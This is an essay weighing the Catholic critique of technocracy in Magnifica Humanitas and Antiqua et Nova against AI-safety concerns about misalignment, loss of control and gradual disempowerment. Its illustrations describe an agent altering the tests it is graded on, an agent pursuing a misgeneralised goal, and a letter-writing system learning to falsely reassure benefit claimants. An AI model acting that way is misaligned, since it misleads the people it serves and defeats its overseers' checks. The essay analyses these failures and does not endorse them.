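Paragraphs 112 and 113 of *Magnifica Humanitas* discuss what Leo regards as an anti-human vision and lead into his criticism of transhumanism. In the lines LaPresse quotes, he fears that "new forms of dehumanisation" will overshadow human dignity, and insists that no machine can ever replace the splendour of humanity.

*Antiqua et Nova* helps to explain this danger. It argues in paragraph 34 that comparing human intelligence too closely with AI encourages people to value one another for the work they can perform. It holds that a person's worth does not depend on skills or success, and remains intact in an unborn child, an unconscious patient or an old person who is suffering. In paragraph 68, it warns that human labour may lose its economic value as AI becomes more powerful. It calls this the logical consequence of the technocratic paradigm, a world enslaved to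 efficiency in which "the cost of humanity must be cut".

The danger that Magnifica Humanitas describes does not require a machine to malfunction. An employer could dismiss everyone over fifty on the advice of software that did what he wanted, and the dismissals would still show contempt for them. Aligning the software better with his wishes would make it more effective at carrying them out. Conversely, engineers who deeply respect human dignity could still train an agent that alters the tests it is supposed to pass. Leo's worry about a false picture of human beings is therefore largely independent of the worry about misaligned systems, and progress on one need not bring progress on the other.

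The Catholic critique of the technocratic paradigm and the concern about misaligned AI overlap in at least one place. People who think of themselves as slow and unreliable machines will probably be quicker to hand their decisions to faster ones, which is a plausible route to gradual disempowerment. An anti-human vision could make disempowerment more likely, even though it doesn't explain why a particular system behaves badly.

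### Cultivated more than built

In paragraph 98, Leo writes that AI is "cultivated" more than "built", which is a real difference between modern AI and most earlier machines. An engineer who builds a bridge chooses each beam and can say what it is for. A language model consists of billions of numbers, which training adjusts little by little to improve the model's output. The developers choose the data, the size of the model and the measure of success, but they do not choose the numbers. Afterwards they can read every number and still not know why the model gave a particular answer.

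The metaphor of cultivation allows for human responsibility, since someone who cultivates a field decides what to sow and is answerable for weeds that spread to a neighbour's land. But it also implies that what grows may differ from what the cultivator wanted. A gardener who plants a seed from an unlabelled packet causes a plant to grow without deciding what kind it will be.

Paragraph 98 is consistent with the idea in paragraph 9 that AI acquires human traits. If anything, it explains how that happens, since a system trained on human writing will absorb habits that no programmer typed in. But paragraph 9 explains technology by pointing to the people behind it, while paragraph 98 implies that those people don't fully know what they have produced. If a system's inner workings remain unknown, nobody can check by inspection whether it has taken on its makers' characteristics, or only some of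 them, or has developed tendencies unlike anyone's. Leo can still hold that human influence is always present, but he has less ground for assuming that it is the only influence.

A defender could answer that paragraph 9 was always about responsibility. On this reading, Leo rejects the excuse that technology just happens, and his four verbs show where to look for the people who must answer for it. Paragraph 98 adds to that responsibility, because someone who releases a thing he doesn't understand is risking other people's safety. This seems the best way to reconcile the two paragraphs. But it weakens the critique as an explanation of misalignment, because knowing who must answer for an accident is different from knowing what caused it. If a farmer's bull gets onto the road, a court can hold the farmer liable without knowing why the bull got out.

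An earlier Vatican document, *Antiqua et Nova*, had already raised the idea that AI may surprise its makers. Paragraphs 3 and 8 refer to systems that find solutions their programmers did not foresee, and paragraph 44 refers to deep neural networks whose route to a solution is hard to understand. In that paragraph, the two departments mainly worry that this makes it difficult to say who is responsible when things go wrong. They respond, much as a defender of Leo would, by insisting that ultimate responsibility must rest with the human decision-makers.

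### Imitation without understanding

In paragraph 99, immediately after describing systems whose workings nobody knows, Leo writes that AI only imitates intelligence and does not understand what it produces. The obvious objection is that if nobody knows how these systems work, he can't be sure that they lack understanding.

The Catholic answer is that denying intelligence to machines never depended on examining their inner workings. *Antiqua et Nova* argues that human intelligence belongs to a whole person, body and soul together, who grows up, has relationships, seeks truth and can savour what is good and beautiful. People call a machine intelligent when it can produce suitable responses, and *Antiqua et Nova* objects in paragraph 11 that this standard ignores how the machine arrives at them. A footnote to paragraph 10 adds that even if a general AI one day appeared truly intelligent, "it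 would still remain functional in nature".

Paragraphs 98 and 99 of Leo's text make different kinds of claim. Paragraph 98 describes a limit to what engineers currently know, which research could change. Paragraph 99 depends on a philosophical account of what understanding is, and discoveries about a model's numbers are unlikely to change it. Someone who rejects that account, for example because she thinks understanding is the ability to do certain things with information, will find paragraph 99 unconvincing, but her objection does not show that the two paragraphs contradict each other.

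Paragraph 99 does not help us judge how dangerous a system is, because if AI lacks understanding by definition, it lacks it however well it writes software or hides a mistake. A virus understands nothing and can still spread through a city, and the billing agent did not need to understand what a bill is to rewrite its tests. The claim that AI lacks understanding therefore does not imply that it can't work against us.

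Leo's denial may strengthen the case for caution. A human clerk who receives a badly worded instruction usually sees what the manager meant, and asks if he doesn't. A system that reproduces the form of intelligent work without grasping its point might follow the wording literally, or pursue a high score, and produce results the clerk would have found absurd. On this view, a lack of understanding is one reason to expect unintended behaviour. It is not a complete explanation, because a system could represent its developers' wishes accurately and still act against them if training had rewarded something else.

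The earlier note also uses the language of imitation. In a footnote to paragraph 8, the Vatican departments explain that they use words such as "predict" figuratively and do not mean to treat the machine as a person. Safety researchers use "pursues" in much the same way.

### Control and assigned goals in *Antiqua et Nova*

The most relevant paragraph on misalignment in the earlier note is 45, which is in the general chapter on ethics and applies to all AI systems. It says that it is essential to identify the objectives that people give to these systems. It grants that the systems may learn on their own and sometimes follow paths that humans cannot reconstruct, but says that they "ultimately pursue goals that humans have assigned to them". It then warns that, as models become more capable of independent learning, the ability to keep control over them "may effectively diminish".

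These two sentences are in tension. If a system always pursues its assigned goals, it is hard to see why losing control should be a special worry, except that the wrong person might have assigned them. The departments still conclude by asking how to ensure that AI systems are ordered to the good of people and not against them, which is close to the question that alignment researchers ask.

Whether the sentence about assigned goals in paragraph 45 is true depends on what "assigned" means. It fits the billing agent, whose engineers assigned the score it pursued, but not the coin agent, because nobody had assigned it a place to go. If failures like the coin agent's occur in more capable systems, the sentence is false as a general description of how AI works, and a reader who relied on it would look for the person who set the goal when there might be none.

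Leo's paragraph 98 is a better starting point in this respect. Describing AI as cultivated leaves room for a difference between what people assign and what a system learns. The metaphor does not itself imply that a system may come to pursue something its makers never wanted, but it makes that conclusion easier to reach than the earlier wording did.

### Superintelligence and extinction

The Vatican note *Antiqua et Nova*, which Francis approved on 14 January 2025 and which is dated 28 January, names the more dramatic possibilities of AI. It mentions artificial general intelligence, a single system able to perform any task within the scope of human intelligence, in paragraphs 9 and 104, and both passages concern AI in general.

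In paragraph 9 the departments mention researchers who hope to build such a system and others who argue that it could reach "superintelligence", surpassing human intellectual capacities. They add that some people fear these possibilities, "even if hypothetical", could one day eclipse the human person, and that others welcome the prospect. A footnote to this passage describes the views of transhumanists, who hope to overcome biological limits, and posthumanists, who expect technology to alter human identity altogether, and criticises both for treating the body as an obstacle. The footnote does not discuss the fear that superintelligence might escape human control.

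In paragraph 104, part of a section on AI and the relationship with God, the departments observe that in some cases humanity is increasingly "ceding control" of the world's resources to machines. This resembles passive loss of control, but they do not ask how anyone would regain it. They turn instead to the optimism of some scientists and futurists about general AI, and then to people who look to AI for meaning. In paragraph 105 they call substituting a human artefact for God idolatry, and argue that people who do this are really worshipping humanity, which becomes enslaved to its own work. This is a spiritual warning, and it would apply even to a chatbot that worked perfectly.

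The phrase "existential risk" appears in paragraph 101, in the section on warfare. The departments reason that machines that can kill precisely on their own are a small step from machines capable of large-scale destruction. They report that some AI researchers therefore fear that "such technology" could act in ways that threaten the survival of whole regions or even of humanity. They say this danger demands serious attention and connect it with the Church's long-standing concern about weapons that kill great numbers of civilians.

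This is a serious statement, but it unusually treats existential risk as an extension of autonomous weapons. Researchers who fear extinction from AI are often thinking about capable systems in general, including systems that nobody designed as weapons. An agent with access to money, computers and people willing to follow instructions might do great harm without controlling a missile. The departments instead tie the risk to the decision to arm a machine, which people could refuse to make.

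In paragraph 102, *Magnifica Humanitas* says that the theoretical risks of AI deserve attention, but that the "more immediate and pressing concern" is how people with malicious intentions might misuse the technology. It argues that AI, like any tool, extends human power, and that the atrocities of history are reason enough to expect abuse. The supporting footnote quotes Francis on sophisticated weapons in the wrong hands and the danger of terrorist attacks.

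The departments also treat intended harm as worse than unintended harm elsewhere in the note, on a much smaller matter. In paragraph 86 they say that false information AI produces without anyone meaning it to can have grave consequences. In paragraph 87 they call deliberate manipulation, such as deepfakes, "even more troubling".

This ranking was defensible in January 2025, when fraud with faked voices and images was already happening and extinction was a theoretical risk. It also follows from the principle in paragraph 39 that only a human being is a moral agent, since a person who wants to do harm is guilty in a way that a malfunctioning system cannot be. But guilt is not a measure of danger, because an unintended failure can kill more people than a crime. The argument that misuse is the more immediate danger has also weakened, now that AI agents have begun to attack outside systems without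 being told to.

### What a comparison with the encyclical can show

Magnifica Humanitas focuses more on present dangers. Babel, private digital power, values in design and an anti-human vision are all recognisable in today's companies, without any assumptions about future systems. Leo's acknowledgement that nobody knows the inner workings of AI also concerns existing systems. The 2025 note is more explicit about superintelligence and human survival, but the passages that mention them explain less about why an ordinary model might surprise its developers.

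Searching for words such as "superintelligence" or "extinction" would be a poor way to measure what Leo leaves out, because it would miss paragraph 98 and the passage on alignment among his remedies. *Magnifica Humanitas* has five chapters and 245 numbered points, by LaPresse's count, and the emphasis of its diagnosis doesn't prove that the rest omits misalignment. The main images and definitions do direct attention to makers, owners and users. A reader who wants an account of how a system comes to act against all three has to develop one from the remark about cultivation.

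In September 2026, Reuters reported that Leo's encyclical calls AI weapons "practically beyond any human reach to govern them". This might seem to go further, but the wording deserves some caution because a short quotation in a news report can lose its context, and much depends on what "govern" refers to.

It could mean that weapons act too fast or too independently for a commander to direct them, which would be loss of control in the sense AI researchers use. It could also mean that governments have failed to agree on rules, so the weapons spread without any effective law. In that case, every weapon might obey its operator exactly, and the problem would be the lack of agreement between states.

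*Antiqua et Nova* uses similar language and is ambiguous in a similar way. In paragraph 99 the departments warn that autonomous weapons make war easier to start, and that this could expand the instruments of war "well beyond the scope of human oversight" and set off a destabilising arms race. The mention of an arms race suggests they are thinking mostly about rival states, though they object separately in paragraph 100 to weapons that identify and strike targets without direct human intervention.

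On either reading, the phrase that Reuters reported applies to weapons, so it doesn't show what Leo thinks of AI as a whole or that he expects civilian systems to escape their makers' control. Paragraph 98 is better evidence on both points, though its language is much milder, because it describes how people make AI in general.

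## The view that the critique already covers loss of control

Paragraph 98 of *Magnifica Humanitas* allows for systems that surprise their makers. Some readers will think that the rest of the encyclical already explains why people lose control of such systems, and that Leo XIV therefore did not need to discuss misalignment separately. On this view, people who want power and judge everything by efficiency will build machines they cannot control and hand them decisions that people ought to make.

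No Catholic writer seems to have argued outright that the critique already covers loss of control. Crisis Magazine's *The Pope Against Technocracy* comes close. It mentions the fear of a superintelligence that treats people as an impediment, but it describes Leo's own concern as the gradual reorganisation of life around technocracy. Some Catholic thinkers do take the danger seriously, as the Vatican's AI adviser Paolo Benanti does in *How the Catholic Church thinks about superintelligence*, but that is different from claiming that the critique explains it.

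The most direct sentence on loss of control comes from the International Theological Commission, a body of theologians that advises the Vatican. It wrote that where people consciously weaken or abandon parts of human intelligence, artificial general intelligence could have consequences that "risk escaping human control". William Jones of the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, quotes this in Compact's *How the Pope Can Fight AI Disaster*. But it is one sentence in a document about transhumanism, and Jones, writing before the encyclical appeared, still thought the Holy See had put little emphasis on catastrophic risk. Anyone assessing the argument therefore has to reconstruct it from the papal texts, from people who welcomed the encyclical and from secular writers with similar ideas.

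### Racing for dominance

The theologian Carmody Grey made the general claim in the *Financial Times*, writing that Leo places the ethics of AI "downstream" of deeper convictions about what human life is for, according to Jacobin's *The Human Soul of the Fight to Control AI* (2026). Talk About's *Building Babel or Rebuilding Jerusalem* (2026) also treats the technocratic paradigm as the deeper problem in Leo's diagnosis. Jacobin doubts Grey's description, partly because Leo did not continue the broad consultation that Francis had introduced. That may be a fair complaint about how the Vatican wrote the text, but it has little bearing on whether the causal claim is true.

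Applied to loss of control, the claim is that a desire for dominance leads to unsafe systems. The best testimony for this comes from inside the industry. Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, spoke at the Vatican when Leo presented the encyclical on 25 May 2026. In his speech, which the company published as *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"* (2026), he said that every leading AI laboratory, including his own, works under incentives that can conflict with doing the right thing. He named the need to stay commercially viable and at the front of research, geopolitical pressure, and "the older, plainer pressures of pride and ambition". He added that these incentives would always influence people in the laboratories, however sincere they were. So he asked for critics outside the industry whom "the incentives cannot bend".

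Such pressure can produce an unsafe system that nobody wants. In an invented case, two companies compete for a market worth 100. If both spend three months testing their models, or if both skip the tests, each takes 50. If only one skips, it arrives first and takes 80. Each company that skips adds a one-in-ten chance of an accident that would cost each company 100, so every skip costs each of them 10 on average.

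If the rival tests, a company gets 70 by skipping and 50 by testing. If the rival skips, the company gets 30 by skipping and 10 by testing. Skipping is better either way, so both companies skip and get 30 each, when they could have had 50 each if both had tested.

The critique explains this trap rather well. Suppose the accident would also do damage of 1,000 to the public. A company that cared about the public as much as about itself would count another 100 in average losses from skipping the test, and would test whatever its rival did. The trap exists only because each company leaves the public out of its calculation, and Leo means leaving out everything except profit when he objects to deciding by profit "alone". However, the example doesn't depend on pride, since two modest companies that only wanted to survive would fall into the same trap.

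Leo's remedy for this kind of competition is to "disarm" AI. At the launch he said he had chosen the strong word deliberately because the moment needed words that attract attention, according to Catholic News Service's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI*. Leo means more than weapons, since the encyclical connects disarming with the "desire to secure geopolitical or commercial dominance". John Clark Levin, in *Pope Leo’s First AI Encyclical*, a commentary published on the day of the launch, reads the word as direct support for international work on the safety of artificial general intelligence. He points to the rivalry between the United States and China, which could lead both to cut corners on safety as they hurry towards systems that surpass human abilities.

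This reading fits Leo's wording, since anyone who wants to end a race for dominance has reason to support agreements that slow it. Leo also writes that disarming technology means "preventing it from dominating humanity", which could almost describe loss of control. But in the sentence before, he rejects the assumption that technical power gives a right to govern, which only people make. Levin concedes, with an "alas", that Leo does not explicitly discuss misalignment or catastrophic risk in the passage, though he thinks it prepares the ground for such a discussion. Levin is therefore inferring international support for AI safety from the text, and he is probably right that Leo would welcome it.

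The causal argument is weaker at explaining what goes wrong inside the system. If a bridge collapses after a hurried contract, investigators need to know who was in a hurry, but they also need to know which joint failed so that engineers can check it on other bridges. The race explains why a company did not look for altered tests, but not why training favoured altering them or where an inspector should look. Leo does not claim to know these things, and he said at the launch that the Church does not "possess technical answers".

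Levin and Olah also both think much of the danger comes from something other than rivalry. Levin thinks the vast majority of AI risk comes from the way training can give models goals and abilities their developers did not intend. Olah told the Vatican audience, much as Leo writes in paragraph 98, that AI models are "grown". He said that his own team, which studies what happens inside the models, keeps finding things that are "mysterious, even unsettling", including internal states that work somewhat like fear or grief, and that he didn't know what this meant. He treated the incentives and the strangeness of the models as separate matters. He named the global poor, human flourishing and the nature of AI models as the three questions on which the Church could help most, and did not include loss of control.

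A defender can reply that the race between companies also affects how much anyone knows about the models. It takes time to find out what a model has learned, and a company that fears its rivals allows less time. This is a good reply, and it means that the critique covers more than the decision to release a system, since it can also explain why companies train models faster than researchers can study them. But the critique gives no reason to expect that researchers with plenty of time would understand the models well enough.

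Blaming incentives can also become an excuse. A company can say that it would gladly slow down if its competitors did, and Guardini's remark about "alleged necessity" applies exactly to that company. Olah did not use the argument this way, since he wanted outsiders to criticise laboratories that fail. But he also said that "if this technology is coming, it must go well", which leaves aside whether it has to come. Leo warns against change that technocratic thinking presents as "necessary and inevitable". In Just Tech's *The Pope's Love Letter to Humanity at the Dawn of AI*, the legal scholar Anna Su similarly describes AI as a moral order that presents itself as inevitable. The critique goes further than Olah's speech here, because it lets people ask whether anyone should build a system that nobody can control, as well as how to build it carefully.

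### Pursuing one measure

The second argument is that a misaligned system resembles the technocratic paradigm, and it would apply even if nobody were racing. Leo writes that when technology becomes the standard for judging everything, it "begins to dictate what matters and what can be discarded". The billing agent seems to behave this way. It cared about the tests because they determined its score, and it discarded the accuracy of the bills because no points depended on it. On this argument, a misaligned system is the technocratic paradigm in its purest form, since it pursues one measure without the hesitations that might stop a person.

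A secular writer, the science fiction author Ted Chiang, noticed the likeness more than eight years before the encyclical. His BuzzFeed News essay *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (Chiang, 2017) starts from Elon Musk's example of an AI that is given the seemingly harmless task of picking strawberries and pursues it until strawberry fields cover the planet. Chiang answers that such machines already exist, because corporations pursue growth with the same single-mindedness. In a passage quoted in MetaFilter's *Corporations are robots, my friend* (2017), he writes that companies need to "wake up" and see that a larger market share "isn't a good reason to ignore all other considerations". This is very close to Leo's objection to letting efficiency and profit alone decide.

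Chiang's conclusion is the opposite of the one a defender of the critique needs. He thought that technology billionaires who feared a ruthless superintelligence were imagining their own business methods, and had "unconsciously created a devil in their own image". The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) that this likeness is not evidence against the danger. Stars resemble fusion power plants, but nobody concludes that fusion power plants will therefore never exist. Several of his readers thought he had missed the point, because Chiang was criticising capitalism and used AI only as a way of looking at it. That may be a kinder reading of the essay, but Alexander is right that the likeness doesn't count against the danger.

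His reply also limits the Catholic version. If the likeness between misaligned AI and a greedy company doesn't show that misaligned AI is imaginary, it doesn't show that the two have the same cause or need the same cure either. Alexander accepts that corporations and a future superintelligence would resemble each other, because both are what he calls optimisation processes, which push relentlessly towards one result. But he also lists evolution, which favours whatever reproduces and has no managers or mentality. A process can therefore sacrifice everything to one measure without anybody having adopted a technocratic outlook, so that outlook is one of several sources of such processes.

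Corporations also differ from AI systems in that they consist of people, which matters for any remedy. Alexander notes that Facebook in a sense "knows" that people value friendships away from the screen, because the people in it know this, but nothing rewards the company for acting on the knowledge. Its employees can still refuse an order, talk to a journalist or resign. Chiang's hope that companies will wake up depends on people inside them, and so does a papal appeal to conscience. The billing agent has no one inside it who could object. Its makers can have a change of heart, but they must then change the training, and they need to know what to change.

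Suppose the engineers do have a change of heart and decide that a person's judgement must count alongside the ten tests. A reviewer now reads some of the repairs, chosen at random, and gives a 0 to any that altered the tests. Honest repairs still earn 0.6 on average. Altering the tests still earns 1 unless she catches it. If she reads one repair in five and never misses the trick, altering the tests earns 0.8 on average, so training still favours it. She has to read more than two in five before honest repairs earn more. The engineers have followed the advice to let other considerations count, but whether it works depends on what share of the repairs she reads, which the advice does not specify. Even the two-in-five threshold assumes that the agent never learns a trick she cannot see.

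The likeness is weaker still where nobody chose the measure. A company that pursues profit can at least see the figure in its accounts. In the coin experiment, the agent went to the coin's old position although the researchers had rewarded it only for collecting coins. It did so because the coin's position never varied during training, not because efficiency or profit had crowded out other values, which is what a critic of technocracy would look for. The structural argument therefore covers goal misspecification, where the system pursues a poor measure that people gave it, much better than it covers goal misgeneralisation.

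One of these differences would shrink if companies replaced their staff with AI systems, because fewer people inside a corporation could object. Chiang's comparison would become closer to literally true.

### Handing over decisions bit by bit

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on the replacement of people, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that humanity could permanently lose control without any machine rebelling. They use "alignment" unusually broadly to mean how well any system, whether software or an economy, culture or state, gives people what they want. They ask why these institutions now serve people tolerably well.

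Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or refusing to buy something, but more because institutions need people in order to function. Labour's share of the American economy has stayed at around 60 per cent for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of it. Growers and shippers supply a customer with coffee because she has money, and she mostly has money because someone needs her work. A state that depends on its citizens for taxes, soldiers and cooperation has a reason to educate them and listen to them. Even harmful ideas have limits, because an idea that ruins the people who believe it tends to disappear with them. Kulveit and colleagues say this dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state without it.

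AI could remove the dependence on people. Firms that require close human oversight would lose ground to firms that let faster systems decide. Companies can copy a trained system for the price of computing power, whereas a human expert needs years of training. Once people expect a profession to disappear, they stop training for it, which increases the need to replace them with AI. Strikes also lose force when employers have another source of labour.

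The losses then spread between institutions. Companies enriched by automation can use their money to influence laws and public opinion, and a government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to represent its citizens. People might remain comfortable for a long time while losing their influence, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In the worse case, absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until many cannot meet basic needs. They think this could end in human extinction and say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing it.

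The papal critique fits this account better than it fits the billing agent, because it has always concerned what happens to people who let something else judge for them. Leo warns that careless use of AI can weaken "personal creativity and judgment", and that people risk delegating decisions about jobs, credit and reputation entirely to automated systems. He fears that users of artificial companions may gradually lose the desire for human relationships. Kulveit and colleagues likewise expect people to turn to AI for affection and patience that other people do not readily offer. The theological commission's sentence about abandoned intelligence is also relevant, as is a list of principles quoted in Noema's *Only God Can Save Us* that condemns "uncontrollable systems" together with "over-delegating decisions".

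The two accounts also support each other. Leo insists that financial assistance cannot be the only answer to poverty, because people should be able to live with dignity through their own work. Levin thinks this conflicts with universal basic income, and doubts that Leo has considered an economy in which machines do most of the work. Kulveit and colleagues give a reason for Leo's position that does not depend on the dignity of labour. People who live on payments from the state or from the owners of AI have nothing to withhold if the payments shrink. Leo, in turn, can object to something that is hard to criticise under their definition of alignment. If an institution is aligned when it gives people what they want, then it serves a population well even if machines have led that population to want very little. Kulveit and colleagues notice that culture shapes preferences, and they worry that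 people would lose the ability to steer it. Leo can say more simply that people who have come to want so little have lost something good, even if they do not miss it.

Even so, "surrendered judgement" may be the wrong description of the process. An insurer whose staff read every claim could lose its customers to a competitor that lets an AI system settle claims in seconds and charges less. Its managers would have refused to give up human judgement, and the insurer would go bankrupt after each customer made a small, sensible choice about a premium. Kulveit and colleagues write that those who resist the pressure "will eventually be displaced by those who do not". The theological commission spoke of people who weaken their intelligence "consciously", but in this case nobody needs to decide to do that.

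Leo closes his third chapter by saying that the choice between Babel and Jerusalem "begins within each one of us", but that inner choice alone would not have saved the insurer. He also wants communities and governments to share decisions about data and algorithms with the companies. A rule that applied to both insurers would remove the disadvantage of keeping human staff. So the critique can accommodate the mechanism, provided its readers take its political proposals as seriously as its moral teaching.

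*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) takes a similar view of where to act. It classes gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents, with no single defining event. It places much of the necessary risk management downstream, in how society integrates AI and whether people's needs are still met. Grey's metaphor implies that reform should start upstream, with the purpose of human life. Both could be right, but changing society's sense of purpose would probably take longer than passing a law about who may settle insurance claims.

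It is also uncertain whether the process would run to its end. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, observes that they all assume AI will keep advancing without interruption while people lose influence. The scenarios depend heavily on this assumption. Customers without wages buy less, which might slow the companies that dismissed them, and people who were losing their livelihoods might elect governments that restrict AI while votes still count. Kulveit and colleagues answer the second point by predicting that rich companies would influence politics first, but nobody can test that prediction yet. If they are wrong, the danger they describe may not arrive, even though the Catholic critique fits their account closely.

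If they are right, the critique still does not cover misalignment in the narrow sense. The insurer's system may do exactly what the insurer wants, settling claims quickly and cheaply, and thousands of systems that also work as intended could together leave people with no say in how their society runs. Kulveit and colleagues stress that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough to prevent this. Conversely, a society could keep every important decision in human hands, with staff reading every insurance claim, and its engineers could still train an agent that learns the wrong goal, like the one that goes to where the coin used to be.

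## The view that the critique misses misaligned systems

The coin agent learned the wrong goal even though the researchers who trained it were not in a race and had not handed over any decisions. Several writers who follow AI closely think that failures of this kind, in far more capable systems, could be the worst danger the technology poses. They were disappointed that *Magnifica Humanitas* does not discuss this danger, though most of them welcomed the encyclical in other respects.

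### What the critics expected to find

In *Pope Leo XIV is concerned about AI*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström hoped the Church would join a broad alliance against the recklessness of the leading AI companies. He thought Leo XIV should have weighed the harms of automation against the prosperity it has brought, but he was ready to forgive that for the sake of the alliance. He considered it a "worse flaw" that Leo did not discuss existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival, from a misaligned superintelligence. He feared readers would conclude that this danger is "too remote or speculative to merit serious attention".

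Transformer's *What the Pope got wrong* (2026) blames the encyclical's shortcomings on a "failure to take truly transformative AI seriously". It says much of the encyclical reads like an AI ethics paper from 2022, concerned with biased algorithms, water use and control over data. On jobs, for instance, Leo recommends retraining, which might help the workers of one closed factory but would do little in an economy where companies had automated most work. The article adds that Leo never mentions artificial general intelligence, although the Vatican's note *Antiqua et Nova* had discussed it sixteen months earlier.

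The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz summarised the encyclical paragraph by paragraph in *RTMH*. He was disappointed that Leo denies that AIs can think or be minds, and that Leo therefore deals only with relatively mundane dangers. His other disappointment, with Leo's economics, has no bearing on misalignment. Mowshowitz also asks what sets AI apart from earlier technology. When Leo objects that automated decisions lack compassion and mercy, Mowshowitz answers that law books lack them too.

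Paragraph 98 gives the best answer to this question, since AI systems are grown, unlike phones or law books. But Leo offers that paragraph as a preface. The dangers he then lists, such as dependence on ready-made answers, unfair selection and monopoly, would remain even if engineers understood their systems perfectly.

Dean Ball, a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, wrote the most widely quoted criticism. In posts that Mowshowitz reproduces, he calls the encyclical's denial of machine thought "a punt of the highest order", meaning an evasion. Ball wants the Church to consider what people should do once they are no longer "the smartest entities on the planet". He says he is not asking the Pope to grant AI a soul or feelings.

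A Catholic analyst replies in ChinaTalk's *Render Unto Caesar, Not Unto Claude* (2026) that Leo takes a clear position, which follows from what the Church believes about the human person, rather than avoiding the question. Ball and the analyst can both be right, because Leo's firm view on whether machines understand does not explain how people should live alongside machines that outperform them.

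Ball and Häggström make different complaints. Ball's question would arise even if a superintelligence obeyed its makers perfectly, while Häggström is worried about one that does not. Misalignment also doesn't require superintelligence, as the billing agent example shows. A reader commenting on the Transformer article objected that nobody knows whether AI progress will keep accelerating or level off, and that warning about risks many people see as exaggerated could be counterproductive. That is a reason for a pope to be careful with forecasts, but not a reason to leave out misalignment, which researchers have already observed in existing systems and Leo could have described without predicting anything.

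Other readers think the critics wanted a different sort of document. In an interview for *The Pope isn't AGI-pilled* (Field, 2026), Sister Susan Francois of the Sisters of St. Joseph of Peace said "It's not about AI" and described the encyclical as a social teaching document about protecting the human person. *What does Magnifica Humanitas say to Catholics today?* (Atienza, 2026) likewise presents it as a letter on society in a time of AI. The Jesuit Michael McCarthy told Boston College that he was most struck by "how little there is about AI as such".

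This reply answers some of the criticism. A pope writing a moral letter should not be expected to estimate the probability of a catastrophe or name the tests a company must run. Brian Boyd, who works with faith groups for the Future of Life Institute, made a similar point to Field when he called the encyclical "more of a call to arms than a specific set of marching orders". His institute is very concerned about catastrophic risk, so he had no obvious motive to excuse the omission.

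The reply works less well against Häggström, because Leo does go into detail when he wants to. He discusses how early children should have smartphones and whether investigators can reconstruct a weapon system's decisions. He also gives several paragraphs to transhumanism, which the analyst at ChinaTalk describes as "almost sci-fi" and a minority view even among technologists. He therefore had room for a few sentences on misaligned systems.

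### Makers' ends and what their systems do

The critics have a stronger argument than the one about missing vocabulary, though none of them sets it out in full. What the makers want and whether their system does it are separate questions. To see how the answers combine, suppose a government office uses an AI system to write to people appealing the refusal of a disability payment.

| | The system does what its makers intend | The system pursues something else |
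|---|---|---|
| The makers want everyone who qualifies to get the money | The letters tell people which documents they need, and those who qualify receive the payment | The letters reassure everybody, because reassured people rate them highly, and many who qualify miss the deadline |
| The makers want people to give up | The letters confuse people until they stop writing | The system discovers that paying people closes their cases fastest, and the office loses the money it hoped to save |

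Leo's critique applies most directly to the letters that are meant to confuse people. The officials have considered only cost, and the system has taken on their characteristics, as one would expect from paragraph 9 of the encyclical. People who want to stop the letters can look for whoever ordered them, and a court, a newspaper or an election might then end the practice.

Better alignment would only make this case worse, as with the employer whose software dismisses everyone over fifty. A clerk writing such letters may take pity on somebody, or write so clumsily that people see through the trick, but a reliable system does neither. A critic who discussed only alignment would miss half the cases in the table.

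Leo makes this point himself in paragraph 107. He writes that people should not be satisfied with the "moralization of machines", which he equates with alignment, unless they can also discuss the ethical frameworks openly. Otherwise those who control AI will "impose their own moral vision". Häggström calls this one of the encyclical's highlights and counts the concentration of power among the most central issues, so he and Leo do not disagree about the officials.

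The paragraph also applies when well-meaning makers get what they want, because somebody has to decide who counts as well-meaning. Tim Hwang of the Institute for Christian Machine Intelligence said in the ChinaTalk discussion that the companies' wish to treat AI safety as neutral has created "an aristocracy of AI alignment". Mowshowitz reads the same paragraph as a standard call for obstruction, in which every designated group has to give its approval. Their disagreement is political and would remain even if every system behaved exactly as designed.

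More important here, paragraph 107 treats the danger as a few people imposing their moral vision on the machines, which assumes that they can. Those who worry about misalignment doubt this. In the cases on the right of the table, nobody's vision has prevailed, whether the officials' or the reformers'.

### A laboratory that does everything right

Suppose a non-profit laboratory builds the system for the benefits office. It has no investors or rivals, it publishes its methods, and a named person answers for every decision. It also invites groups of disabled people to help choose the measure used to train the system. They reject speed and cost, and propose that claimants rate each letter from 1 to 5 when they receive it. This gives the people affected a direct say, which is close to what Leo asks for.

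Now suppose 100 people write in. Sixty of them qualify but still need a form from a doctor, and forty do not qualify. If the system is honest, it tells the sixty to get the form, and they rate the letter 3 because getting the form is a nuisance. It tells the forty that they will not succeed, and they rate the letter 1. The average rating is 2.2. A letter saying that the case is going well gets a 4 from everybody. Training favours the higher rating, so after enough rounds the system reassures people whatever the state of their case. The sixty never send the form and miss the deadline.

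Leo's definition of the technocratic paradigm does not fit this failure, because efficiency, control and profit did not drive any of the decisions. Human choices still lie behind it, since people chose the ratings and when to collect them. But they made those choices out of respect for the claimants, and it would be odd to accuse them of succumbing to a technocratic mentality.

Good will did help afterwards. The disabled people's groups hear about the missed deadlines and complain, and the laboratory, which has no sales to protect, listens. It now collects the ratings after each case has ended. The sixty who followed the honest letter have their money and give it a 5, the forty still give it a 1, and the average is 3.4. The people the system falsely reassured have all lost their cases and give its letter a 1, so training now favours the honest letter. A company with a contract to defend might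 have taken a year longer to make the change, or denied that anything was wrong.

The correction worked because people could see the harm within months and the office could reopen the cases. If the same system also decided payments, it might learn a rule that failed only in cases unlike any in its training. The ratings would look fine until such cases arrived, and the engineers could have good character and still not know where to look. When a failure is hard to see or impossible to undo, safety depends on the makers' knowledge as well as their intentions.

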